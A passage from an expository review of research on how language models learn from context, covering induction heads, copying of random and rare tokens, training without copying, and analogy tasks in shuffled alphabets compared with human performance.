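Niu and colleagues built such a task from random tokens and called it literal sequence copying. The prompt consists of a random pattern, a target token, a random gap and the same pattern again. In "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids", the pattern is "Category 40 ids" and the correct continuation is "node". The experimenters ran 1,000 prompts for each setting and counted an answer as correct only if the target was the model's most probable next token. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia, in per cent, with a gap as long as the pattern:

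| Model size | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 70 million | 6.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 160 million | 45.4 | 51.8 | 60.0 |
| 410 million | 96.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 93.0 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| 12 billion | 98.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters scored between 93 and 100 per cent, and the four Llama models scored at least 99.7 per cent. The smallest models did no better than picking a token from the prompt at random, which would succeed about 5 per cent of the time with patterns of ten tokens.

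The failures of the small models are a little surprising, since Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models of similar size. The results probably differ because the two groups measured different things. An induction head can raise the probability of the right token, and so lower the loss, without making that token the most probable one.

Memorized training text can't explain the high scores. If the tokens came from a list of only a thousand words, a pattern of ten tokens plus a target could take 10³³ forms, while Pythia trained on about 3 × 10¹¹ tokens. The chance that a given sequence occurred in the training data would be less than one in 10²¹. Word-sequence statistics can't explain the scores either, because the experimenters chose the target at random and nothing in ordinary English makes "node" likely after "ids".

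The model learned from its training data that texts repeat themselves. In the sample of the Pile that Şahin and colleagues used, 31.7 per cent of tokens completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. But memorization, in the sense used here, means storing the sequences to be repeated, not learning a general habit of repetition.

Niu and colleagues say in one place that their result refutes the findings of Golchin and colleagues, and in another that it is consistent with them. The second description is more accurate, because how well a model copies random tokens doesn't show how much memorization contributes to a benchmark score.

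The high scores don't establish that the models run an independent symbolic algorithm either. The tokens came from the Brown corpus, a collection of English text, and were mostly frequent whole words. The second copy of the pattern was always exact and uninterrupted. A mechanism that works well only for common tokens and exact repeats would score as well on this test as a fully general rule. The same researchers found that accuracy falls when the tokens are rarer.

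The error rates in the table hint that the models don't simply apply [A][B] … [A] → [B]. That rule needs only the last token of the pattern, so the pattern's length shouldn't matter unless the last token also occurs elsewhere in the prompt. Yet the 1.4-billion-parameter model made errors on 7 per cent of prompts with five-token patterns and 0.3 per cent of those with twenty-token patterns. The model probably uses several preceding tokens, as the two-token matches in the Redwood replication also suggest.

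### Separate routes for tokens and meanings

A model that can copy random tokens may not use the same mechanism for all its other in-context learning. Translation, for example, is hard to explain this way. One tokenizer splits the French "pommes de terre" into four tokens and "potatoes" into two, so a head that copies one token at a time can't match them up.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words. They used prompts in which a random sequence ends in a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing"), and then repeats up to the "w". They recorded each head's output just before the repeated "w" and patched it into a prompt with other tokens in its first half. A head that copies one token at a time would affect only the prediction of "w". If patching a head also made "ax" more likely one step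 later, the head was probably carrying the whole word.

Some heads affected the token after next when the text being copied was a word. When the experimenters replaced the word with random tokens as a control, the largest of these effects were at most a third as big. The heads that copy words, which the paper calls concept induction heads, were mostly different from the heads that copy single tokens. Concept induction heads attended to the end of the next word, while the token-copying heads attended to the next token.

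The experimenters then gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms, using 1,024 prompts per task, and ablated each set of heads. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

- Without the token-copying heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense sequences, but it could still translate and find synonyms.
- Without the concept heads, translation, synonyms and antonyms suffered, while nonsense copying was unaffected.
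- Copying ordinary English words survived either ablation, since either set of heads was enough.

When the group switched off 32 token-copying heads, the same model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word. In another experiment, the group took the output of the concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and patched it into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". These heads evidently carry something close to a word's meaning, which the model can express in whatever language the prompt requires.

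Random tokens are useful for testing whether a model follows the copying rule because it can't repeat them by remembering their meaning and putting it back into words, as it could with an English sentence. The heads that come closest to following the rule matter least for the tasks most people mean by in-context learning.

Some heads seem to do both jobs, and the separation between the two kinds of head was weaker for single-token words. Ablating the token-copying heads also gave less clear results in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model than in the other three models, which matters because Niu and colleagues rely mainly on Pythia.

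### Training a model not to copy

Ablation can show what a finished model uses, but not whether it had to learn copying before it could learn anything else. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis suggests it might have, since copying and other abilities improved together. Şahin and colleagues tested this with a training method called HAPAX, named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. When a pair of neighbouring tokens has already occurred in the same context, HAPAX leaves the prediction of the second token out of the loss. The model still reads the repeated text, but training doesn't reward it for predicting that text by copying.

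The experimenters trained a model with a billion parameters by the HAPAX method and another in the ordinary way, both on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. Learning from fewer tokens didn't by itself explain the difference. In a control run, the experimenters left out the same number of predictions at random places. After 5,000 training steps, accuracy at repeating random tokens was 93.5 per cent for the control model, 93.7 for the ordinary model and 13.3 for the HAPAX model.

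They then gave both models five worked examples of each of 34 tasks that require producing something new, such as a country's capital. Average accuracy was 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model and 19.5 per cent for the HAPAX model. Some tasks reuse the same few answers, so the correct one is often already in the prompt. When the experimenters chose examples that didn't contain the correct answer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 15.1 per cent and the HAPAX model's rose to 22.1 per cent. On three tasks with whole sentences, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent, so much of its original accuracy on those tasks probably came from copying a label rather than learning the task.

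The HAPAX model's lead in this second comparison may be misleading. Its training penalized it for wrongly predicting a repetition but didn't reward it for correctly predicting one, so training discouraged it from repeating the prompt. Its accuracy at repeating ordinary text declined during training. A bias against repetition helps when the answer is never in the prompt. The safer conclusion is that the model lost most of its ability to copy but still did about as well on tasks that don't require copying. Both models also learned these tasks at similar points in training.

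In the same experiment, the ordinary model showed the sudden jump in the difference between early and late loss that Olsson and colleagues had observed. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the difference using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, and the jump disappeared. The original measure covers all tokens, and nearly a third of these complete a repeated pair, so it mostly tracks copying. Induction heads may well account for most in-context learning by that measure without explaining most of the ability to learn tasks from examples.

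The main results come from one training run per method, and models that get about a fifth of the answers right may not be representative of much more capable ones. The HAPAX model also kept about a third of the ordinary model's copying ability, so the remaining induction heads could still have helped. A stricter version, which also excluded near-repeats such as the same word with and without a leading space, cut random copying by 89 per cent. When the answer was absent from the examples, this version did better than the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly, but with the usual prompts it did worse on 17 of 24. It left out more than half of all predictions, so it may have done worse partly because it had less to learn from.

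## Copying gets worse as tokens get rarer

The near-perfect copying scores came from prompts made mostly of common English words. A rule over variables should work equally well on rare tokens, so Niu and colleagues repeated the copying test with tokens from every part of the vocabulary. Accuracy fell as the tokens became rarer. This drop is the main evidence that language models don't copy by an independent symbolic algorithm.

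### Accuracy by token index

The prompts had the same form as before, with patterns and gaps of ten tokens, but each prompt drew all its tokens from a single band of a thousand consecutive token indices. Pythia's vocabulary has 51 such bands. The lowest band contains single characters, short fragments and the most common words. The band that starts at 45,000 contains strings that the tokenizer joined late in its training because they were less common in the training text.

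A token's index only determines its row in the embedding table, so a trend across the bands must come from some property of the tokens that changes with the index. Frequency is the obvious candidate.

Niu and colleagues measured the trend with Pearson's correlation, which is −1 if accuracy falls in a straight line as the index rises and 0 if there is no linear trend. They report a strong negative correlation at every Pythia size and in all four Llama models. The table gives some of the correlations and their squares, which are the share of the variation in accuracy between bands that a straight line accounts for. The Llama values cover the first 100,000 tokens.

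| Model | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | −0.70 | 49% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | −0.70 | 49% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | −0.76 | 58% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −0.89 | 80% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.74 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −0.63 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, Instruct | −0.94 | 88% |

If there were no trend, a correlation this strong would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries for each of these models. Other pattern and gap lengths gave similar results. Pythia and Llama 3 use different tokenizers and training data, so a quirk of one vocabulary is unlikely to explain the trend.

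As a control, the experimenters ran the same test with common whole words. The Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters copied these with 98.6 to 99.9 per cent accuracy, higher than their accuracy on any band.

In the Llama models, accuracy also drops sharply at exactly index 100,000, where the tokens that Meta added for other languages begin. The indices on either side of this point are almost the same, so the drop must come from the kind of token. Niu and colleagues describe the added tokens as rare, but these tokens also belong to other languages, so we can't tell from the drop whether rarity or language matters.

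### The size of the drop

A correlation measures how closely the accuracies follow a straight line, but not how steep the line is. If one model's accuracy fell steadily from 99 to 98 per cent across the bands and another's from 99 to 50, both would have a correlation of −1, but only the first would be almost token-invariant. Niu and colleagues plot the accuracy for each band, but for finished models they report only the correlations in the text, not how many percentage points the models lose.

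A rough calculation shows how small a drop could produce these correlations. Suppose that each band had 1,000 prompts, as in the group's other tests, and that accuracy was around 99 per cent. The measured accuracy of a band would then vary a little by chance, even if nothing about the tokens mattered. For a steady drop of D percentage points from the lowest band to the highest:

- chance variation in each band: √(0.99 × 0.01 / 1000), or about 0.31 percentage points
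- variation between bands due to the drop: D/√12
- squared correlation: (D²/12) / (D²/12 + 0.31²)
- setting this to 0.49, the value for a correlation of −0.70, gives D ≈ 1.1

A loss of about one percentage point would therefore be enough for a correlation of −0.70, but a loss of thirty points could produce the same correlation if the bands also differed in ways unrelated to their order. The correlations are good evidence that accuracy depends on the tokens, but they don't show whether the dependence is slight or severe.

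Of the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the base model has the weakest correlation in the table and the Instruct version has the strongest. Meta made the Instruct version by training the finished base model further to follow instructions, so any given token was equally rare in the original training of both. Both copied common words perfectly with ten-token patterns. The extra training may have made the model worse at copying rare tokens, or the base model may be so close to 100 per cent in most bands that chance variation hides much of its trend.

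Some evidence suggests that instruction training weakens copying. When the pattern was a single common word and the gap was ten tokens long, the base model got 92.0 per cent of prompts right and the Instruct version got 39.6 per cent. Copying can therefore get much worse even when the tokens are equally common.

### What an exact rule predicts

A short computer program could find the earlier copy of the pattern and print the token that came after it. It would only need to check whether two tokens are the same. Two copies of token 45,000 are as identical as two copies of token 500, so the program would do equally well in every band.

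A rule might still make mistakes when a token happens to occur twice. Each prompt requires 21 random draws, ten for the pattern, one for the target and ten for the gap. With a thousand tokens to draw from, there is about a 2 per cent chance that the last token of the pattern also turns up somewhere else in the first 21 positions. A rule that searched for that token alone might then copy the wrong successor. But all the bands are equally wide, so this would happen equally often in each of them and couldn't produce a slope. (The common whole words came from a different pool, so the comparison between them and the bands lacks this safeguard.)

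Any fault unrelated to which tokens are in the prompt would also lower accuracy equally for common and rare tokens. A mechanism that failed at random on one prompt in ten would score 90 per cent at every token frequency. A fall in accuracy as tokens get rarer is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than an imperfect score alone, because it means that some step between the prompt and the answer depends on the content of the tokens.

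Niu and colleagues present their result as a direct refutation of Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction heads complete a pattern whatever its tokens are. The claim is false in its strict form if it is about the model's answers. But the new experiment recorded only the final answers, so it doesn't test a claim about where induction heads attend.

Niu and colleagues argue that fuzzy matching, in which a head also matches similar tokens, can't explain why copying gets worse as tokens get rarer, because it doesn't depend on how common a token is. The second copy of the pattern is exact in every frequency band, and a head that matches similar tokens should also match identical ones.

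That argument works unless rare tokens' vectors resemble one another more than common tokens' vectors do, which they might if training has seldom adjusted them. Suppose the correct position gets a raw attention score of 10 and twenty other positions each get 0. After the softmax, the correct position receives 1/(1 + 20e⁻¹⁰) of the attention, or 99.9 per cent. If the vectors are so similar that the other positions each score 8, its share falls to 1/(1 + 20e⁻²), or 27 per cent. The same head, doing the same calculation, would then copy common tokens almost perfectly and rare ones badly.

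Fuzzy matching combined with crowded vectors could therefore explain why copying gets worse as tokens get rarer. This still wouldn't support the idea of an independent symbolic algorithm, because how well the head matches a token would depend on which token it is.

### What else changes with the index

The index is only a rough stand-in for frequency, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Averaging within a band removes most of the effect of individual tokens' oddities, but not differences between whole bands. Tokens with a high index tend to be longer and probably include more names, technical terms and leftover fragments. Any of these differences could affect copying.

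The control test suggests that frequency isn't the only thing that affects copying accuracy. The models copied ordinary whole words more accurately than tokens in the lowest band, even though most tokens in that band are among the most common. This may be because fragments such as "er" rarely stand alone in real text, which makes a random sequence of fragments more unusual than a random sequence of words. A better experiment would compare common and rare tokens of the same kind, such as whole English words of equal length.

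Some high-index tokens may hardly have occurred in training. When a tokenizer's vocabulary comes from one text and the model trains on another, a string can enter the vocabulary but almost never appear in the training text. Fragments like "safeguar" are also rare, because a later merge absorbed them completely. Training adjusts a token's embedding in response to text that contains the token, so the embeddings of these rare tokens stay close to their random starting points. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes how to detect such under-trained tokens automatically.

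A small number of under-trained tokens would be enough to produce the correlations in the table. If a model could never output 11 of the thousand tokens in the highest band, it would fail 1.1 per cent of the time in that band. If the number of such tokens rose steadily from none in the lowest band to 11 in the highest, the correlation would be about −0.70 by the calculation above, even if the model copied every other token equally well.

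The study reports no screening for such tokens. The experimenters could check for them by grouping the errors by target. If a few targets account for most of the errors in the high bands, the problem is a small number of defective tokens. If the errors are spread across the whole band, copying does get weaker as tokens get rarer. The experimenters could also remove every token that an automatic detector flags and rerun the test.

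Strictly speaking, even a few defective tokens violate token invariance. But most people who think models run symbolic algorithms would probably not care about an exception for tokens the model never had a chance to learn.

### Frequency and few-shot arithmetic

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found a frequency effect that under-trained tokens can't explain. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, they gave models a few worked examples of an arithmetic task, then asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" to test whether accuracy depended on how often the numbers occurred in the training data. Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on the Pile, as Pythia later was.

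They counted every whole number of up to six digits in the Pile, which suggests that counting tokens directly instead of relying on the token index might be feasible, at least for Pythia.

For each task, Razeghi and colleagues sorted the numbers by frequency and calculated a performance gap:

- performance gap = average accuracy on the most frequent 10 per cent − average accuracy on the least frequent 10 per cent

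This measures the size of the difference, which a correlation does not. The table shows some of the results for GPT-J, with accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points. For the arithmetic tasks, frequency is how often the first number in the question occurs. For the conversions, it is how often the number occurs within five words of the unit.

| Task | Worked examples | Accuracy | Gap |
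|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Addition, written as "#" | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| Addition, written as "#" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Hours to minutes | 16 | 42.8 | 80.1 |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5 | 38.8 |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6 | 0.0 |

The experimenters drew only from the 200 most frequent numbers, and even the "rare" ones occurred on the order of millions of times in the training data. The model had plenty of opportunity to learn all of them, but it did far better on multiplication questions that began with a frequent number than on those that began with a less frequent one.

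The tasks written with "#" come closest to learning a rule in context, because the model has to work out from the examples that the symbol means addition. With more examples, accuracy rose mainly on the frequent numbers, so the gap between frequent and rare numbers widened. This is hard to reconcile with the model having found a rule that applies to all numbers alike.

Converting decades to years was an exception. The rule is to add a zero, and with eight examples the model applied it with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Razeghi and colleagues think the task was probably simple enough for the model to generalize, although they acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing. Accuracy that high also leaves very little room for a gap between frequent and infrequent numbers. Still, a model can apparently treat common and less common items alike on some simple tasks, at least when all of them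 are fairly frequent. Copying is also simple, but the copying test included much rarer tokens.

Razeghi and colleagues make no claim about causes. Small and round numbers are common in ordinary text and are also easier to multiply, so part of the gap may not be caused by training frequency. A model may also remember products it has seen. In the two-example multiplication test, the gap rose from 77.6 to 89.9 points when the experimenters sorted the questions by how often the first number and the correct answer occurred near each other. One would expect this increase if the model partly recalled its answers.

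Recall can't explain why accuracy falls on rarer tokens in the copying test, because the target is random, but some of those tokens may be under-trained. The arithmetic test avoids under-trained tokens, though recall could explain its results. Neither study therefore shows that a model copies well-trained tokens less accurately when they are less common. Showing that would require running the copying test on tokens that all occurred often in training, some much more often than others.

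### Finding the step that fails

To copy a token, a model has to turn the prompt's tokens into vectors different enough to tell apart, match the repeated pattern to its first copy, and score the target above every other token in the vocabulary. Only the matching step is the rule. The other two resemble reading the prompt and writing down the answer, and a program with a perfect rule would still make mistakes if either were unreliable.

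A model might find the right token and still output the wrong one for several reasons. The target's score may be close to that of a token with a similar vector. Rare tokens may also start with lower scores, since a model trained on ordinary text learns that they seldom come next. And if the last token of the pattern has a usual continuation, such as the "d" that almost always follows "safeguar", other parts of the model will raise that continuation's score.

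Results on common words suggest that copying competes with other predictions. Copying was more reliable when the match was longer. With a gap of ten, the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters completed 82.2 per cent of one-token patterns, 97.6 per cent of two-token patterns and 99.9 per cent of ten-token patterns. If rare tokens match less cleanly or face stronger competing predictions, testing with ten-token patterns may partly hide the difficulty of copying them.

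The experiment by Niu and colleagues can't separate these possibilities because the pattern, the target and the gap all become rarer together. A follow-up could keep the gap tokens common and use rare tokens only in the pattern or only as the target. It should also record how much attention the induction heads pay to the target's position just before the answer. The different explanations predict different results:

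| Cause of the errors | Accuracy with a rare pattern and common target | Accuracy with a common pattern and rare target | Attention to the target's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reading or matching of rare tokens | falls | changes little | falls when the pattern is rare |
| Difficulty outputting rare tokens | changes little | falls | stays high |
| Usual continuations of fragments | falls | changes little | stays high |

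These predictions are idealized. For instance, the target's own vector contributes to the key at its position, so a rare target might slightly disturb the matching.

An intervention would make the conclusion firmer. Experimenters could idealize the attention weights, as in the Redwood replication, here by forcing the induction heads to attend to the correct position when the tokens are rare. If accuracy recovered, the heads must have been attending to the wrong position. If it didn't, the problem would be in what the heads copy or in what happens afterwards.

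When the heads attend to the wrong token, the model may have encoded the tokens poorly, or the heads may have matched them poorly. To find out which, experimenters could train a simple classifier to identify each token from the residual stream that feeds into the heads. If the classifier confuses the same rare tokens as the heads do, the model probably encoded them poorly. If it identifies them easily, the information is there and the matching step fails to use it.

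If the errors arise only at the output, the model could be following the copying rule internally for every token and sometimes failing to produce the result. It would still not be token-invariant, but it could still be using variables. If the matching itself gets worse for rare tokens that the model can read and output, the rule depends on which token is being copied, when it should work the same way for all of them. The slope that Niu and colleagues found is compatible with either explanation, so it is evidence against token invariance in the model as a whole but does not show that the copying step lacks it.

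## The same rule with gaps, new positions and unfamiliar alphabets

A model could treat rare and common tokens alike and still lack a general rule, because its answers might depend on the layout of the prompt or on what kind of prompt it resembles. Resemblance still misleads recent models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares their answers to riddles with their answers to questions that contain no trick. GPT-5.4 got 91.1 per cent of the riddles right but only 43.5 per cent of the questions without a trick. On about two thirds of these questions, it reasoned inventively, as if there were a trick to find. Of the models tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoided this.

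Riddles draw on so much knowledge of language and the world that it is hard to say which step went wrong. Niu and colleagues built simpler tests from random tokens, in which the rule stays the same and the layout changes. These prompts show the three tasks (the first follows the paper's template, with the inserted tokens in italics):

- **Copying with gaps:** Category 40 ids *Garlic right* total node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids *Production Content* total … The answer is "node".
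- **Word index:** 40 ids node -> ids; Tim crane yes -> crane; total mark Yolk -> … The answer is "mark", the second word of the last list.
- **Word content:** 40 ids node -> gluten; … ids Tim yes -> … The answer is "gluten", because "ids" goes with that label wherever it stands in the list.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The copying patterns have ten tokens, the word-index lists have four words, and the word-content prompts use two target words and two labels.

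| Task | Setting | Pythia, 12 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying with gaps | no gap | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| | 5 inserted tokens | 84.4 | 97.3 |
| | 10 inserted tokens | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Word index | first word | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| | second word | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| | third word | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| | fourth word | 90.1 | 99.1 |
| Word content | no distractors | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| | 2 distractors | 95.0 | 99.1 |
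| | 5 distractors | 82.3 | 90.7 |
| | 10 distractors | 66.9 | 71.8 |

### Gaps inside the pattern

The inserted tokens differ between the two copies, but "total" comes directly before the answer in both. A head that followed [A][B] … [A] → [B] exactly would find the earlier "total" and copy "node". The gap should not affect the result unless "total" also occurred elsewhere in the prompt.

Pythia's accuracy still fell by almost 30 percentage points, probably because a gap leaves only one matching token directly before the answer. With five inserted tokens, Pythia did about as well as it had when simply copying one-token patterns. With ten, the prompt is also much longer (53 tokens, against 13 for a one-token pattern), so the model has more wrong positions to attend to.

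The model can't be following a strict rule that needs two matching tokens in a row either, because that rule would find no match after a gap and would almost always fail. The model seems to combine evidence from matches of different lengths, and it probably also uses the part of the pattern before the gap. The Instruct version of Llama 3.1 did badly on one-token patterns but completed 93.2 per cent of patterns with five inserted tokens.

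A wrong answer here may not be a failure to apply the rule, because the prompt contains no example of a repetition that skips over a gap. By the second "total", the text has differed from the first copy for two tokens (or ten, in the harder setting), and a sensible reader might conclude that the repetition is over. A fairer test would start the prompt with several completed repetitions that contain gaps. If accuracy recovered, it would mean that the model had been able to apply the rule but lacked evidence that it should.

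### Positions and distractors

The word-index errors are harder to attribute to ambiguous prompts. Unless a word occurs twice in a list, a single example shows which position to copy from, so a program that knew only the possible rules would get every prompt right. Pythia did well when the answer was the first or last word, but its accuracy for words in the middle was close to 25 per cent, the accuracy expected from picking one of the four words at random.

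The first word in a list follows a semicolon and the last comes just before the arrow, so an attention head can find either without counting. The second and third words have no such marker. "Copy the last word" and "copy the second word" are equally simple as rules over positions, so a system that represented position as a variable should handle both. These models seem to have good methods for particular positions but no general one. The easy positions also differ between models. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters returned the first word 34.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.3 per cent for the Pythia model of that size.

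The models may have failed to work out the position from the examples, or they may have worked it out and then failed to find it in the last list. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these failures, but the wrong answers might. A model that inferred the second position but located it imprecisely would mostly return the first or third word. A model that hadn't inferred a position would spread its answers over the list or default to the first or last word. Experimenters could also state the position in words and see whether accuracy improves.

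In the word-content task, guessing between the two labels would already give 50 per cent. If Pythia always named one of the two labels and guessed whenever it didn't know, its 66.9 per cent with ten distractors would mean that it knew the answer on only about a third of the prompts:

- accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, where k is the share of prompts on which the model knows the answer
- setting this to 0.669 gives k ≈ 0.34

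The rule can still be recovered from the prompt. As long as the distractors don't repeat, the last list shares just one word with the earlier ones, and the label that went with that word is the answer. But distractors make it harder both to work out which word matters in the examples and to spot that word in the last list. Adding distractors to only the examples or only the last list would test these two steps separately. Without that comparison, the fall in accuracy is evidence against layout invariance but doesn't show which step fails.

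### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Returning a word from a list requires only copying. In letter-string analogies, the model also has to change the string. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", most people say that "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". The rule is to replace the last item with its successor, and it should work in any ordered set of symbols.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two recent small models, a Gemma model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, largely solved this rule in the ordinary alphabet after two examples. Both did worse on the reverse rule, in which the first letter changes to the one before it ("b c d" to "a c d"). After two examples, Gemma gave the right first letter on 23.6 per cent of these prompts and the right third letter, which doesn't change, on all of them. It apparently could identify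 which letter to leave alone but usually couldn't step back to the previous letter. The alphabet's order contains the same information in either direction, but people nearly always write it forwards.

The main experiments with unfamiliar alphabets used older models and grew out of a 2023 study in which the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of letter-string problem, and they concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it. Because the ordinary alphabet is everywhere in the training data, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response: Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, put the letters in a new order and also used steps of two letters instead of one, and found that GPT-3 did worse.

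Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with an ordered list of other symbols. Every prompt showed the new order, so no one had to remember it. They gave the problems to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

On the simplest problems, people got 75.4 per cent right across all the alphabets, and the three models got between 35.0 and 48.8 per cent. People did about equally well in every alphabet, but the models' accuracy fell as the alphabet became less familiar, and fell furthest with symbols. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) found the same kind of decline in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

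Layout affected people too, however. When the problem added a complication, such as a longer or reversed target string, their accuracy dropped to 35.8 per cent, against 27.1 for GPT-4. On these harder problems, people also did much worse with symbols than with letters. Many of the human participants would therefore also fail if having a rule meant applying it equally well across tokens and layouts.

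### A difficulty with counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered both critiques, working from an earlier version of the second. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to find each letter's place in a list, and that language models are known to count badly. On this view, the model may have the right rule but fail at the counting needed to apply it.

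To separate the two, they let GPT-4 write and run code. One of their alphabets contains the stretches "k w b f z t" and "q a h v g m". The example changed "q a h v" to "q a h m", and the question was what "k w b f" should become. GPT-4 solved it as follows:

1. It wrote a few lines of code to look up each letter's position. Counting from 0, "v" is at 15 and "m" at 17.
2. It concluded that the last letter moves two places and the others stay.
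3. It applied the same move to "f", which gave "t", and answered "k w b t".

With code, GPT-4 got 40 of 60 problems right when the step was one letter and 30 of 60 when it was two. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of about 200 people. Without code, it did significantly worse. Accuracy with code was nearly the same on a second, newly made alphabet, so GPT-4 hadn't simply memorized published problems.

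Some of the errors also came from reasonable readings of the example. In an alphabet that begins "x y l k w", changing "x k l y w" to "x y l k w" could mean sorting the letters or swapping the second and fourth. The two rules give different answers for "h r q a j", and only sorting counted as correct. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors followed a valid alternative rule. In Lewis and Mitchell's experiment, 39 per cent of human errors did.

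The comparison doesn't isolate counting, though. When GPT-4 couldn't use code, the prompt told it to give only the answer. With code it could also write out its reasoning at length, and that alone might have helped. Counting also affects which rule a model infers. When the task was to extend a sequence by a step of two, GPT-4 got nine of ten problems wrong because it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure the step in the example.

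The experiment gives evidence both for and against a symbolic algorithm. The program GPT-4 wrote is independent of the tokens, since it handles letters only by their positions, and a model that can write such a program from one example has in some sense inferred the rule. But an interpreter outside the network ran the program, and the network didn't show the same independence when it had to do the whole task within its own layers.

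### Can the models take a single step?

If counting were the only difficulty, a model that could name the next and previous symbol in a new alphabet should also solve the analogies. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) tested this with newer models in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* They compared the models with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine on the same five problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of keyboard symbols. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

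| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 60 | 39 | 14 |

All four models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar, while the children didn't. In a separate check, the experimenters asked the models which symbol comes one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this well in all three alphabets, although its accuracy on the analogies fell by 22 points. Llama had trouble with this check as well as the analogies. Not knowing the order could therefore explain much of Llama's failure but not Claude's. Webb and colleagues could still reply that a step is harder inside a larger problem than on its own, and all the models were less reliable at two steps than at one.

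A further check tested the models on one rule at a time. They had no difficulty in any alphabet with rules that only repeat symbols ("c d" to "c d d"), but in the symbol list they often failed on rules that require the previous symbol or the symbol two places on. Repetition is close to what induction heads do, and it requires no knowledge of an order. Stevenson and colleagues link the models' difficulty with previous symbols to the argument of McCoy and colleagues (2024) that language models are shaped by their training to predict what comes next. They also suggest that models need an order stored in their weights and can't reliably build a new one from a list in the prompt.

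The wrong answers show that models sometimes fail to infer the rule, too. If "a b" changes to "a c c", then "g h" should change to "g i i", but a model sometimes answered "g c c", as if the rule were to write two copies of "c". These literal answers made up 21 per cent of Gemma's responses and 13 per cent of GPT-4o's, and people never gave them. Claude more often made only one of two required changes, such as repeating the last letter without moving it forward. This suggests that Claude had worked out only part of the rule, or had worked it out but applied it incompletely.

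The models and people weren't given exactly the same material. The models received the names of the Greek letters instead of the characters, and they got an extra worked example. The example should have helped them, so it can't explain why they did worse than people. The spelled-out names might have made Greek harder for the models, but they did worst with the symbols, which were the same for everyone.

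### New symbols in the same grid

Repetition rules also survived a change of symbols in another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments. Their digit matrices are three-by-three grids, written as text, with one number missing. In the grid "2 5 6 / 5 6 2 / 6 2 _", every row contains the same three digits, so the answer is 5. The experimenters replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols in one version and moved the blank to a random place in another. These are the accuracies in per cent:

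| | Digits | Symbols | Moved blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |

New symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, but moving the blank lowered it by 33 percentage points. So on this task GPT-4 came close to token invariance but was far from layout invariance. However, the symbol version left out problems in which digits increase or decrease, since the symbols have no order, and kept only rules about which items are the same and which are different.

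When asked where the blank was in a simple matrix, GPT-4 gave the right location for all nine possible positions, so it probably interpreted the question correctly. When the blank comes last, the answer is also the next item in the text, so a model can solve the puzzle by continuing the pattern as it would any other. It can't do this when the blank is elsewhere. The models thus seem to have learned a procedure for continuing a grid that works with any symbols but not in every direction.

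### When the words carry meaning

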